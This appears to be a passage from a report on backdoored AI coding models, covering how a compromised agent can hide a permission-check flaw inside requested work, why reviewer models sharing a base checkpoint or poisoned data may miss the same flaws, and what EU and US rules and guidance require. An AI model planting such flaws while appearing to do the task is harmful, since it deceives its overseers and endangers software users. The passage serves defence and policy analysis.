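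None of this helps if the payload is a flaw in the code the developer asked for. Suppose an agent changes `>=` to `>` in a check on a user's permissions. It edits a file it is allowed to edit, inside its sandbox, without using the network. The commit looks like the requested work. Once the developer accepts it, the flaw leaves the sandbox with the rest of the code. Only testing, static analysis or careful review can catch it then.

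### Reviewers of different origin

A team can have a second model review the code that the first one writes. Two reviewers that each miss 20% of flaws would together miss 4% if their mistakes were independent, but 20% if they always missed the same flaws. The second model is therefore most useful if its mistakes have different causes from the first model's.

Models built on the same checkpoint can share a backdoor, as the defect and clone detectors did in the 2023 experiments. Fine-tuning on clean data can weaken a backdoor, so two such models with different training may respond differently to the same trigger, but a team can't rely on that.

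Choosing a reviewer model with a different base model isn't enough if both models learned from the same poisoned data. Chen and colleagues (2026) found that natural backdoors carried over between models trained on the same dataset. There is still good reason to use a reviewer of different origin, but they didn't measure how many flaws one would catch in code from a backdoored model, and the size of the benefit is unknown.

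It can also be hard to tell whether two models are related, because most publishers on Hugging Face don't name a base model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes research on inferring whether one model is a fine-tuned or distilled version of another. For now, a team is probably safest choosing a reviewer model from a different developer that documents its training, and also using static analysis.

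### Laws and guidance

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is binding on manufacturers that sell software or connected devices in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, Article 14 has required them to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. They must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours.

The Act's main duties begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to take due care when they build third-party components, including open-source ones, into a product, and draw up a bill of materials covering at least its top-level dependencies. The Act doesn't mention learned backdoors. If a company sold a coding tool containing a backdoored model and learned that someone was exploiting the backdoor, it would probably have to report it as a vulnerability in its product. It is less clear whether a checkpoint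 on its own counts as software, which the Act defines as computer code.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have measures, where appropriate, against poisoning attacks that manipulate training data or "pre-trained components used in training". A backdoored checkpoint fits the second category well. But the duty falls only on providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, and ordinary coding assistants are not classed as high-risk.

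The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first date applies to uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and the second to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Since August 2025, Article 55 has separately required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect them adequately against cyberattacks, even if they release the weights openly. Someone who uploads a small fine-tuned model is very unlikely to be covered by Article 55.

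The guidance is voluntary. The G7 group states that its list creates no requirements, and Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) contrasts it with the AI Act's binding duties. CISA's broader *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) covers all software, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* confirms that this includes AI software.

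NIST's *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) advises organisations to verify where an acquired model came from and test it before use. The 2025 edition of OWASP's *Top 10 for LLM Applications* lists data and model poisoning among its main risks and describes backdoors that stay hidden until a trigger appears. Neither document is law, but a customer can require a supplier to follow its advice by contract.

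The guidance covers learned backdoors in freely shared models, but it isn't binding. The EU laws mostly regulate the companies that put these models into products. A hobbyist who publishes a model for free, outside any commercial activity, generally doesn't have a manufacturer's duties under the Cyber Resilience Act. Computer-crime laws may apply to someone who deliberately plants a backdoor, but they don't require anyone to check a model before sharing it.
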